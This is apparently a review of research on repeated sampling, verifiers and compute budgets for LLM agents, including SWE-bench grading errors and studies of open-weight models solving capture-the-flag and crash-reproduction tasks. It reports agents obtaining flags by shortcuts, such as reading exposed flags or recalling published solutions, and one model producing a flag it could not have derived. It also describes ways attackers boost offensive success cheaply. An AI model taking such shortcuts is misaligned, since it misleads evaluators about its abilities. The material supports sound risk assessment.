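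Brown and colleagues checked the second possibility on GSM8K, the easier set of school mathematics problems, by reading the reasoning behind 105 correct answers. It was sound in 96 of them, even though some came from problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. That explanation is less convincing for the harder MATH problems, because Brown later found sound reasoning behind only a third of the rare correct answers. A verifier that reads the reasoning should give the others a low score, so part of the gap on MATH comes from lucky guesses that no verifier should be expected to find.

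### Asking more judges

Another way to improve selection is to ask several model judges about each answer and accept it only if most of them approve. This works if the judges make different mistakes. If most of them wrongly approve the same answer, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than one judge picked at random.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and each fools a judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% each fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A large panel accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the rest, or 60% of wrong answers. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel does no better than a single judge on correct answers. For a model that is right on 40% of attempts, the limit on success falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

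In general, let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judges accepts. Asking $k$ judges instead of one lowers the limit exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when the vote increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. A rise in wrong acceptances alone is not enough, because right acceptances may rise faster.

Using recorded verdicts from eight judges, Iyengar found that calling a judge repeatedly helped on GPQA but made little difference on MATH-500. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose more in proportion, and the limit on success fell on 61% of the problems. The average limit hardly moved, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money. A third of the wrong answers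 had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved success with 64 attempts by 4.8 points.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A user with a limited budget has to decide how to split it between making attempts and checking them. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot, which is a set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. It estimates $p$, $\tau$ and $f$ from the pilot, allowing them to vary between tasks, and uses the formula to compare possible plans. On tasks outside the pilot, versions of the method came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

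The rule of always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets did not cover even one attempt by Llama-3-70B, but did cover three by the 8B model. The rule of using the whole budget for attempts was nearly optimal on MATH-500, where extra judges did not help, but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue, discarding every patch that the verifier scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

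Stopping as soon as the verifier accepts an answer also saves money, since under the formula further attempts at that task can't improve the result. In simulations on CodeContests, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

The pilot is the main obstacle to using this method in practice. A maintainer would need a set of past bugs with trustworthy tests, and Iyengar warns that the pilot must use the same model as the real work. Many software projects have a history of fixed bugs, so this requirement may be achievable. But a pilot on old, well-described bugs could overstate how well the verifier works on new ones.

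### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

The coverage figures for SWE-bench are calculated as if its hidden tests were a perfect verifier. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 345 patches on the benchmark's leaderboards that the official grading had wrongly marked as passing, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each issue in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on both the reference patch and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand. They found that the original tests were too weak for 23 issues in Lite and 26 in Verified. On those issues, 28.4% of the patches that had passed the original tests in Lite were wrong, as were 15.7% of those in Verified.

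One issue in the plotting library seaborn required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The official test removed the $x$ and $y$ values from the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only an $x$ value was missing.

Some of the 345 errors came from a fault in the grading software, which reads the test log to see which tests passed. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could read a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing this exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. The new tests had also caught some of these.

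The effect on individual scores was small. The leading agent on Verified dropped from 55% to 53.6%, tying it with the agent that had been second. But *UTBoost* could only find faults that its generated tests revealed, so the true count is at least 345.

A later method, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found many more wrongly accepted patches. It used a model to write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then to write new tests that caught them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

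That 20% may be too high, because some rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test used a password that was not text, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it. A reviewer might reasonably accept those patches, since *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue does not mention such passwords.

For repeated sampling, the problem is likely to be worse than these leaderboard figures suggest. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for mathematics problems that also applies here. If only one answer in $N$ passes, the chance that it is wrong is about $N$ times $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass. For example, if a test suite accepts one in 1,000 wrong patches and one patch in 250 passes, a passing patch has about a 25% chance of being wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for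 the paper found more false positives on problems that had needed more attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, where repeated sampling raised the score from 15.9% to 56%, accepted patches are therefore probably wrong more often for issues that took many attempts than for those solved on the first.

### Raising the limit

All these limits apply to a particular verifier, and a better one raises them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved selection without training a new model. In its method, an existing model rates two attempts on a 20-step scale. Each attempt's score is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than the single rating the model prints. This separates attempts that would otherwise tie, as 27% of comparisons did with an ordinary judge. The method also repeats each rating and averages over three criteria: whether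 the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output is in the right form, and whether the log shows errors.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 3 attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, 5 attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |

The method captured about a quarter of the available gain on SWE-bench Verified and over a third on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The attempts came mostly from closed models, but the technique suits local inference because anyone running an open-weight model can read its probabilities directly. Using sixteen ratings instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the improvement coming from the first few. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to shared biases on the harder examples, which averaging can't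 remove.

Models can also learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen3 model on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. This roughly tripled the share of issues for which the model's tests both reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly. But even the best model in the study rarely wrote such tests, so generated tests are still far from a perfect verifier.

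Some tasks already have nearly perfect verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues exclude proof checkers from their argument, because a proof that passes one is correct. When $f$ is zero, only the cost of attempts and the model's own ability limit success. Many security tasks come close to this, because an attacker can tell that an attempt has worked when a program crashes or a secret string turns up on a server.

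## Capture-the-flag agents improved with eight GPU hours

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker with an open-weight model and a small budget could gain from a nearly perfect verifier. Their agent solved 58% of 36 security puzzles in one attempt. They raised this to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, with eight GPU hours (eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card), which they estimated cost under $36.

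The rules barred the agent from using a stronger model, human hints or published solutions. It could learn only from its own attempts and whether each had worked.

### What a flag proves

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, each puzzle hides a secret string called a flag. The puzzle might be an encrypted file, a faulty program or an insecure website, and contestants earn points by submitting the flag. The organisers' software verifies a submission just by comparing it with the correct flag. A contestant has practically no chance of guessing a flag, so the verifier's false-positive rate is close to zero.

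The contestant also learns immediately whether a flag is right, so coverage on these puzzles, unlike on SWE-bench, is a score that a user could achieve. Wei and colleagues' agent can submit a flag at any point and continue if the flag is wrong, so it may submit several flags in one attempt.

Wei and colleagues argue that real attacks come with similar verifiers, because an intruder who reads restricted data or decrypts a message knows that the attack has worked. They call the verifiers in security tasks perfect. That is accurate for the puzzles, but in a real intrusion, how reliably success can be verified depends on the goal. Getting into a server is easier to confirm than having found everything of value on it.

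But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs behind 1,056 flags recovered by six closed and open-weight models. In 72.9% of cases the log showed a working attack, and in another 10.9% the agent had worked out the flag by sound reasoning. Most of the other 16.2% were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and a few came from memory or published solutions.

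In one case, a network failure prevented DeepSeek V4 Pro from downloading the file it needed, but it generated a comment that the puzzle was "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. Faults in the test set-up may therefore account for some of the shortcuts. How an agent found a secret matters when measuring its skill, though not to an attacker who only wants the secret. It matters especially after many attempts, since each one is another chance to find a shortcut.

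### One attempt at three sets of puzzles

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, in a scaffold that researchers at New York University (NYU) had built for such puzzles. They removed the tool that let the agent give up. By default, an attempt could last up to 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and the result of any command it ran. They made 12 attempts at each puzzle and used the pass@k formula to calculate coverage for one to ten attempts.

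The puzzles came from three benchmarks. InterCode CTF takes its tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, NYU CTF from a university-level competition, and Cybench from four professional ones. Ten of the 100 InterCode tasks were unusable, mostly because they relied on servers that no longer ran. Wei and colleagues split the rest into 54 tasks for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

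Their counts of failed tasks give the average number solved in a single attempt:

| Benchmark | Tasks | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF, test set | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| NYU CTF | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The 58% baseline comes from another tally of the 20-round setting, which is about one puzzle higher.

The agent solved over half of the school-level InterCode puzzles but only about 3% of the NYU ones and 6% of Cybench. More attempts and more rounds raised coverage on all three benchmarks, with diminishing returns. But Wei and colleagues compared all five ways of using compute only on the 36 InterCode puzzles, where a 40% gain is eight or nine more flags. Their error bands cover variation between runs of the same puzzles but leave out variation from the choice of puzzles.

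### Five ways to spend the compute

An attacker can use compute while working on the target, or beforehand to prepare a better agent. Wei and colleagues tried three methods that use compute during the attack and two that use it beforehand.

| Method | What changes | When | Attempts per puzzle within eight GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing | On the target | 33 |
| More rounds | The length limit of an attempt | On the target | 5, at 50 rounds each |
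| Prompt rewriting | The instructions, after each failure | On the target | 15 |
| Self-training | The model's parameters | Beforehand | Up to 3 |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold's code | Beforehand | Up to 3 |

Simply repeating the attempt raised the average number of puzzles solved at least once from 20.9 with one attempt to 29.0 with ten. Some of this gain came from recovering from clumsy mistakes. In a single attempt, the agent failed about 2.4 puzzles because the scaffold could not parse its replies, but after ten attempts this caused only 0.1 of the remaining failures. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes and would gain less from recovering from them.

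Longer attempts were less useful. The success rate for a single attempt stopped rising at 40 rounds, partly because the agent tended to get stuck. On one puzzle with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating the same reply in the fifth round and continued until the limit. Once the agent is in a loop like this, starting again gives it a chance to take another path. Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 50 also cut the number of attempts that fit in the budget from 33 to five.

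### Rewriting the prompt after a failure

Prompt rewriting gives each retry some information from earlier attempts, which plain repetition does not. After a failure, the same model reads the log and the advice from earlier failures, then writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the task description and starts the next attempt from scratch.

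Wei and colleagues found that this solved more puzzles than plain repetition for the same number of attempts, and they rated it the most dangerous of the five methods. Their failure counts show how large the difference was:

| Attempts | Solved with plain repetition | Solved with prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

Rewriting was ahead from the second attempt onwards, but always by less than one puzzle. The first row should show no difference, because nothing has been rewritten yet, but it shows the largest. Still, the rewriting runs started behind and overtook the others, so the method probably helps.

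It is less clear whether rewriting helps for the same money. Eight GPU hours covered 33 plain attempts but only 15 with rewriting, so an attempt with rewriting cost about twice as much on average. For roughly the cost of ten plain attempts, which solved 29.0 puzzles, an attacker could make four or five with rewriting, which solved 27 or 28. Wei and colleagues' graph of success against cost still puts rewriting ahead, but their failure counts support only a small advantage per attempt and perhaps none per dollar.

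Learning from failure may matter more on harder tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports that two closed Claude models gained five to seven percentage points on real software flaws when they received the record of their failed run before a second try.

### Self-training and the loss of variety

Self-training turns successful attempts into training data. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on each of the 54 development puzzles, kept the 33 runs that found the flag, and trained the model to imitate them. This required no teacher because the flag check identified the good examples automatically. Collecting the runs took 1.68 GPU hours, training took 4.30, and one attempt at each test puzzle took 1.12, which left 0.90 of the eight hours for repeated attempts.

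The researchers compared training on the 33 runs for five passes and for ten. In their graphs, the model trained for five passes had higher coverage on the test puzzles than the original model at every number of attempts. The model trained for ten passes did best on the development puzzles with a single attempt, but it fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

The likely reason is that training on successes makes the model favor familiar moves over unusual ones. Suppose a model solves an easy puzzle on 50% of attempts and a hard one on 10%. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 2%, because the hard puzzle needs an approach that none of the training runs used. The average success rate per attempt rises from 30% to 41%. But with ten attempts at each puzzle, coverage falls from 83% to 59%, because the chance of solving the hard puzzle at least once is now only 18%.

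Wei and colleagues' failure counts also show a loss of variety. The number of test puzzles on which the agent got stuck repeating itself doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 after ten passes. But the counts don't confirm that five passes helped. By these counts, the model solved 19.8 test puzzles in one attempt before training, 19.2 after five passes and 19.4 after ten. The claim that a model can teach itself from 33 runs therefore rests on a small effect that doesn't appear in one of the paper's tallies.

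Training on more and better examples has a clearer effect. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained the newer open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 486 successful runs, with at most two per puzzle so that easy puzzles would not dominate. Its single-attempt score rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, produced the runs, so this was not self-training. For some puzzles, those models had hints from solutions that people had published.

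Zhuo and colleagues also made the runs they collected more varied without changing the model. Between attempts, they altered incidental details of each puzzle, such as file locations and port numbers. Within four attempts per puzzle, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 of their 658 training puzzles, compared with 156 when every attempt used an identical copy. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 instead of 169. Some of this gain came from getting around faulty set-ups, since a puzzle broken in one configuration might work in the next.

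### Targets that cannot be reset

Repeating attempts and rewriting prompts both require a task that can be reset. Wei and colleagues call such tasks "non-stateful". Their examples include analysing a program file on one's own computer, where the attacker can work on a hundred copies at once. A login page that locks accounts and a website that blocks an address after a suspicious request are "stateful", because each failure changes what the next attempt can do.

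For an agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, the difference is large:

$$1 - 0.9^{1} = 10\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{3} = 27\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%.$$

With 22 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 90%. An attacker limited to one attempt has a 10% chance and can raise it only by preparing a better agent. A 40% relative improvement would bring it to 14%.

Many real targets are somewhere in between, with each failure carrying some risk of ending the attack. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt sets off an alarm that shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

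$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the attacker succeeds before raising the alarm 85% of the time if one failure in 50 triggers it, 53% if one in ten does, and 18% if half do. Free computation doesn't change these figures, because the target's defences limit how many times the attacker can try.

Wei and colleagues model the strict case, in which the attacker gets one attempt. Only preparation and longer attempts can help there. Their failure counts give the number of test puzzles solved in a single attempt after each kind of change:

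| Change to the agent | Puzzles solved in one attempt, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.8 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 20.9 |
| Self-training, five passes | 19.2 |
| Workflow refined twice | 22.8 |
| Workflow refined nine times | 22.6 |

Workflow refinement did best. In this method, the model repeatedly rewrites part of the scaffold's code and receives each new version's score on the development puzzles. Two rounds of refinement and a final test took about 5.5 GPU hours. The refinement eliminated the unreadable replies, which by itself adds almost three solved puzzles. Nine rounds took about 20 GPU hours and did no better, perhaps because a single score per version gives the model little information about what to fix.

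Preparation added about three solved puzzles when the agent had only one attempt, while allowing ten attempts at a resettable puzzle added eight. The one-attempt results still come from puzzles with no active defense. The experiment limited how many times the agent could try, but no alarm went off and no account was locked.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent in practice networks of several machines, first alone and then against defending agents that could tighten security and respond to intrusions. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them. On two networks, one of six machines and one of 30, it captured every flag when undefended and none against the best defence.

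Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that makes security agents. The defenders repaired weaknesses as well as watching for intruders, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the chance to try again. It still shows that a high score against idle machines is weak evidence of how well an agent would attack a defended network.

A one-attempt limit also protects less if the attacker can copy the target. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can gather information about a system and build a replica to practise on. If the target runs software that anyone can download, the attacker can search for a flaw on a copy, resetting it after each failure, and only the final step has to work first time. Locked accounts and alarms protect best against attacks that depend on something the attacker can't copy, such as the target's passwords or its particular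 configuration.

### Newer models and harder puzzles

The 40% gain was measured with one 2024 model on one set of school-level puzzles, and it depends heavily on the starting score. Zhuo and colleagues ran the same Qwen2.5-Coder model in a different scaffold, with up to 40 rounds, and it solved 68.1% of 91 InterCode puzzles in one attempt. A 40% gain from there would mean solving 95%. The gain could be much smaller in a good scaffold because fewer puzzles are left to solve.

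Later experiments with newer open-weight models cover parts of the same ground, though none of those below repeats the five-way comparison. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, made three attempts at each of 39 Cybench puzzles, with up to three flag submissions per attempt. These are average scores for a single attempt that could cost up to $2.10:

| Open-weight model | Cybench puzzles solved |
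|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6% |

Wei and colleagues' agent solved about 6% of Cybench in one attempt. Open-weight models have since improved far more than the 2024 model did with eight GPU hours, and a model that already solves 86% of it can't improve by 40%.

Extra compute still helps the newer models, but by allowing longer attempts. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek V4 Flash would have solved 76.1% of the puzzles if each attempt had stopped at $0.80, ten percentage points less than with the full budget. It averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and was still finding flags after more than 800. By contrast, the 2024 model gained nothing beyond 40 rounds, so Wei and colleagues' preference for many short attempts over a few long ones may not hold for current models.

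Models that fit on a single graphics card are a closer match for the 2024 experiment, because they still fail most of these puzzles. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, to imitate a larger open model on security tasks. The original and trained models were tested on a variant of Cybench that splits its puzzles into 171 smaller steps, with one attempt at each. The original solved 13 steps (7.6%) and the trained model solved 36 (21.1%). This took about 314 GPU hours on workstation cards and, unlike Wei and colleagues' method, a stronger model to learn from. The result is further evidence that training can improve a weak model's first attempt, but it doesn't show that the model could improve without that help or in an afternoon.

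Public puzzles also inflate the models' scores. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions with previously unpublished puzzles. The agents, which used closed models, solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% on the older NYU benchmark. The live puzzles may have been harder, but memory seems to explain part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues told the agents not to use prior knowledge of the NYU puzzles, the share solved fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The picoCTF puzzles in InterCode are public too, so some of the flags in Wei and colleagues' results may have come from memory.

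Repetition may also help less on long puzzles. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave ten models three runs at each of ten challenges and scored how many intermediate checkpoints they reached. The open-weight Qwen3-Next 80B reached 12% on average, and the best model, the closed GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35%. In pilot tests, results generally varied little between runs. If a model stops at about the same checkpoint every time, ten attempts will mostly fail in the same way. Three runs are too few to rule out a rare success, but these results don't suggest that repetition would bring an improvement as large as the one Wei and colleagues saw on school-level puzzles.

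## Reproducing known vulnerabilities with models on one graphics card

Reproducing a flaw in real software can be checked almost as reliably as capturing a flag, because an input file either crashes the program or doesn't. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested how often small open-weight models can write a file that causes the crash. They ran each of twelve configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models three times on each of ten known flaws, and 211 of the 360 runs (59%) succeeded.

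Each run was a separate attempt with a two-hour limit. Within a run, the agent could submit any number of candidate files and see how the program responded. The logs therefore show the effects of both submitting another candidate within a run and starting a new run, and these effects are quite different.

### A crash that the fix prevents

The ten flaws come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 now-fixed flaws in 188 open-source projects. It was built from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. In the standard version of a task, the agent gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw.

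Most of the flaws are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data. A program can often keep running after such an error, so Wang and colleagues compiled each program with a sanitizer, which adds checks around memory operations and stops the program when a check fails. The grading software runs the agent's file on two builds of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. The file must crash the first build but not the second. If it crashes both, it has probably triggered a different flaw.

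An attacker would also accept files that crash a fixed build. Wang and colleagues' agents produced 759 such files, which led to the discovery of nine previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of the programs. But someone reproducing an unfixed flaw has no fixed build to compare against, so they must read the crash report to judge whether they have triggered the right flaw.

### Results by task and model generation

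The models had 4 billion to 35 billion parameters, and each ran on a single NVIDIA card with 96 GB of memory. García-Carrasco and colleagues call it a consumer card, though NVIDIA sells it for professional workstations. The scaffold was a simple coding agent called pi, which had no internet access.

| Program | Size of a known crashing file (bytes) | Successful runs, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 0 | 35 |
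| binutils | 32 | 34 |
| YARA | 0 | 33 |
| libmagic | 12 | 32 |
| libheif | 817 | 25 |
| Wt | 26 | 25 |
| GraphicsMagick | 17 | 15 |
| Assimp | 15,170 | 9 |
| FreeType | 242,272 | 2 |
| OpenSC | 254,219 | 1 |

The success rate was 85.2% on the first six tasks and 18.8% on the last four. Success on FFmpeg and YARA is almost no evidence of the models' ability, because an empty file triggers both flaws, and García-Carrasco and colleagues say almost any input would. Without those two tasks, the success rate is 80.6% on the four remaining easier tasks and just under 50% overall.

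Tasks tend to be harder when the file that crashes the program is long, probably because the file has to satisfy many rules of its format before the program reaches the flawed code. GraphicsMagick is an exception, since a 17-byte file is enough to crash it but most runs failed.

Newer models did much better on the four harder tasks. The cleanest comparison is between the 27-billion-parameter models, because that size exists in all three generations:

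| 27B model | GraphicsMagick and Assimp (6 runs) | FreeType and OpenSC (6 runs) | Total (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit version | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The 4B and 9B models solved none of the harder tasks. The 35B models use only 3 billion of their parameters for each token. In the two generations where García-Carrasco and colleagues could compare them with the 27B models at full precision, the 35B models solved the same number of runs on the harder tasks in less than a fifth of the time.

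These ten tasks are much easier than the benchmark as a whole, so the 59% is not comparable to a score on all of CyberGym. GPT-4.1, a closed model, solved about 9% of all 1,507 tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 70% of the same ten in a preliminary test reported in Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark. The known crashing files are also shorter for the ten tasks, with a median of 29 bytes compared with 259 for the whole set. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 29.6% on CyberGym with an hour per task, according to *CyberFactory* (2026), while the 27B model of the same generation succeeded in 18 of its 30 runs on the ten.

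### More candidates within a run

The agent submitted nothing in 20 of the 360 runs. In the other 340, its first candidate worked 48.5% of the time. When the first failed, the second worked 14.8% of the time, and each later candidate had about a 3% chance of working.

The agent found a working file on the first try in 165 runs and on a later try in 55 of the remaining 175. That makes 220 runs, nine more than the 211 counted as successes. Only the last file submitted in a run counts, so in nine runs the agent apparently found a working file but then submitted a different one last, despite getting immediate feedback.

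Later candidates come mostly from runs on hard tasks, so the fall from 48.5% to 3% doesn't by itself prove that retries within a run are worse than fresh attempts.

The 3% is also misleading as an estimate of a particular run's chance of succeeding on its next try. One agent submitted 243 candidates and never succeeded, although an independent 3% chance per candidate would have given it a 99.9% chance of succeeding between its third candidate and its 243rd.

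### The same wrong byte in 243 files

That agent was working on GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program with a flaw in how it read MNG, an animated image format. One part of an MNG file, the LOOP chunk, should be at least five bytes long, but the program didn't check the length. A shorter chunk made the program read past the end of the data.

Every MNG file must start with the same eight bytes, the first of which is hexadecimal 8A. Files in the related and much more common PNG format start with 89. The agent, an 8-bit version of Qwen3.5 27B, submitted its first file after 43 seconds. The file's LOOP chunk was too short, as required, but its first byte was 89, so GraphicsMagick rejected it before reaching the flawed code.

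The execution server returned an exit code of 0, meaning no crash, and no information about what was wrong with the file. The agent then changed other parts of the file. From candidate 18 onwards, its reasoning repeated word for word, beginning "Still no crash. Let me think about this differently." The agent had produced 243 different files, all starting with 89, when the two-hour limit ended the run.

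The same configuration attempted this task two more times. In one run, the agent wrote the correct first byte from the start and succeeded with its eighth candidate. In the other, it wrote ten files, all with the wrong first byte, and failed.

García-Carrasco and colleagues sorted all 36 GraphicsMagick runs by that byte:

| First byte of the submitted files | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the first candidate | 16 | 12 |
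| Wrong at first, correct later | 7 | 3 |
| Never correct | 13 | 0 |

Three of the 20 runs that started with the wrong byte succeeded (15%), compared with 15 of all 36 runs (42%). An agent that has started badly therefore seems much less likely to succeed than a new one. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of restarting, because weaker models presumably made more of the bad starts and would make them again. Still, the three runs by one configuration show that the same model can get the byte right in one run and wrong in another.

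Some agents recover after repeated failures. In a run with Qwen3.6 27B, the agent submitted 27 failed candidates, then inspected its file byte by byte, noticed the 89 and succeeded with the 28th. On libmagic, the 4B model succeeded with its first candidate in one run, its second in another and its 135th in the third, after 36 minutes. A rule that stopped every run after ten failures would have missed some of these successes.

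The test environment, which had no compiler or Python, caused part of the trouble. In nine of the ten tasks, the agent could learn about a candidate only from the server's reply. Someone working on their own computer could run the program in a debugger and see where it rejected the file, so further candidates might be much more useful.

### Why a fresh attempt is different

A language model produces each new word from all the text in its context, including its earlier mistakes. After writing 20 files that start with the byte 89, it is most likely to write another. A fresh attempt doesn't have those files in its context, so the model chooses the first byte without their influence.

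Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on reasoning problems in *Contextual Drag*. They put one or two wrong solutions into the prompt and told the model to check them before writing its own. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, one wrong solution reduced accuracy from 55% to 31% for the open-weight Qwen3-32B and from 52% to 19% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5, a closed model, fell only from 88% to 82%.

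Accuracy dropped substantially on most of the tests even when the prompt labeled the included solution as wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, where solutions are easy to compare, the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written without it. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answer, whereas a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate as answers were added.

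These were written problems, with no tools or feedback. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in long sequences of steps, where models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. It also reports that larger models are no less affected when they answer without extended reasoning.

Clearing a model's conversation history can improve its results without extra attempts. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) let models write a program and then revise it up to five times. In a second experiment, they kept the limit of six tries but deleted the conversation at a chosen point and gave the model only the original problem. This raised the share of HumanEval programming problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved from 72.6% to 82.3%. All nine models in their results table improved with at least one of the two restart points, though two did slightly worse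 with the other. Most gains were smaller than Llama 3.1 8B's, the models are old, and the problems are short.

Mistakes also persist in files. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved copies of the whole machine while an agent worked, then started new agents from promising copies. Each new agent had an empty context but inherited its predecessor's files. On five command-line tasks with five trials each, this method succeeded in 6 of 25 trials, while starting over with the same budget of one million tokens succeeded in 17. The new agents often kept editing around a wrong solution instead of questioning it. They also had less of the budget left, so inherited mistakes explain only part of the gap. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model.

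Saved work helps when it is correct and hard to recreate. In another of Graviet and Shah's tasks, the agent needed a database that existed only on the saved machine. New agents solved the task in four of five trials with a full copy of that machine and in none without it.

### When to restart

Evidence from coding agents favours letting a run continue over restarting it early. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by open-weight coding agents. They simulated a monitor that stops unpromising runs part-way and spends the rest of the budget on a new run. Letting the original run continue solved more issues at lower cost in 216 of the 224 settings they tried.

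One reason is that a restart throws away useful exploration and leaves fewer tokens for the new run. For example, stopping at 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget leaves only 55,000. Another reason is that nothing in the first 20,000 tokens reliably distinguished successful runs from failed ones on the same issue, and the monitors tested did no better than chance.

Most issues also had the same outcome on nearly every attempt. On a scale where 1 means all attempts at an issue end alike, the agents scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Retrying can only help on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as it did on GraphicsMagick.

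Restarting at a well-chosen moment can still raise the success rate. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes 240 fresh runs that replaced failed ones from the point where a restart looked best. They succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing from the same point. Restarting every run at the tenth step would have lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. The researchers chose the restart points using estimates for both restarting and continuing, which an ordinary user would not have.

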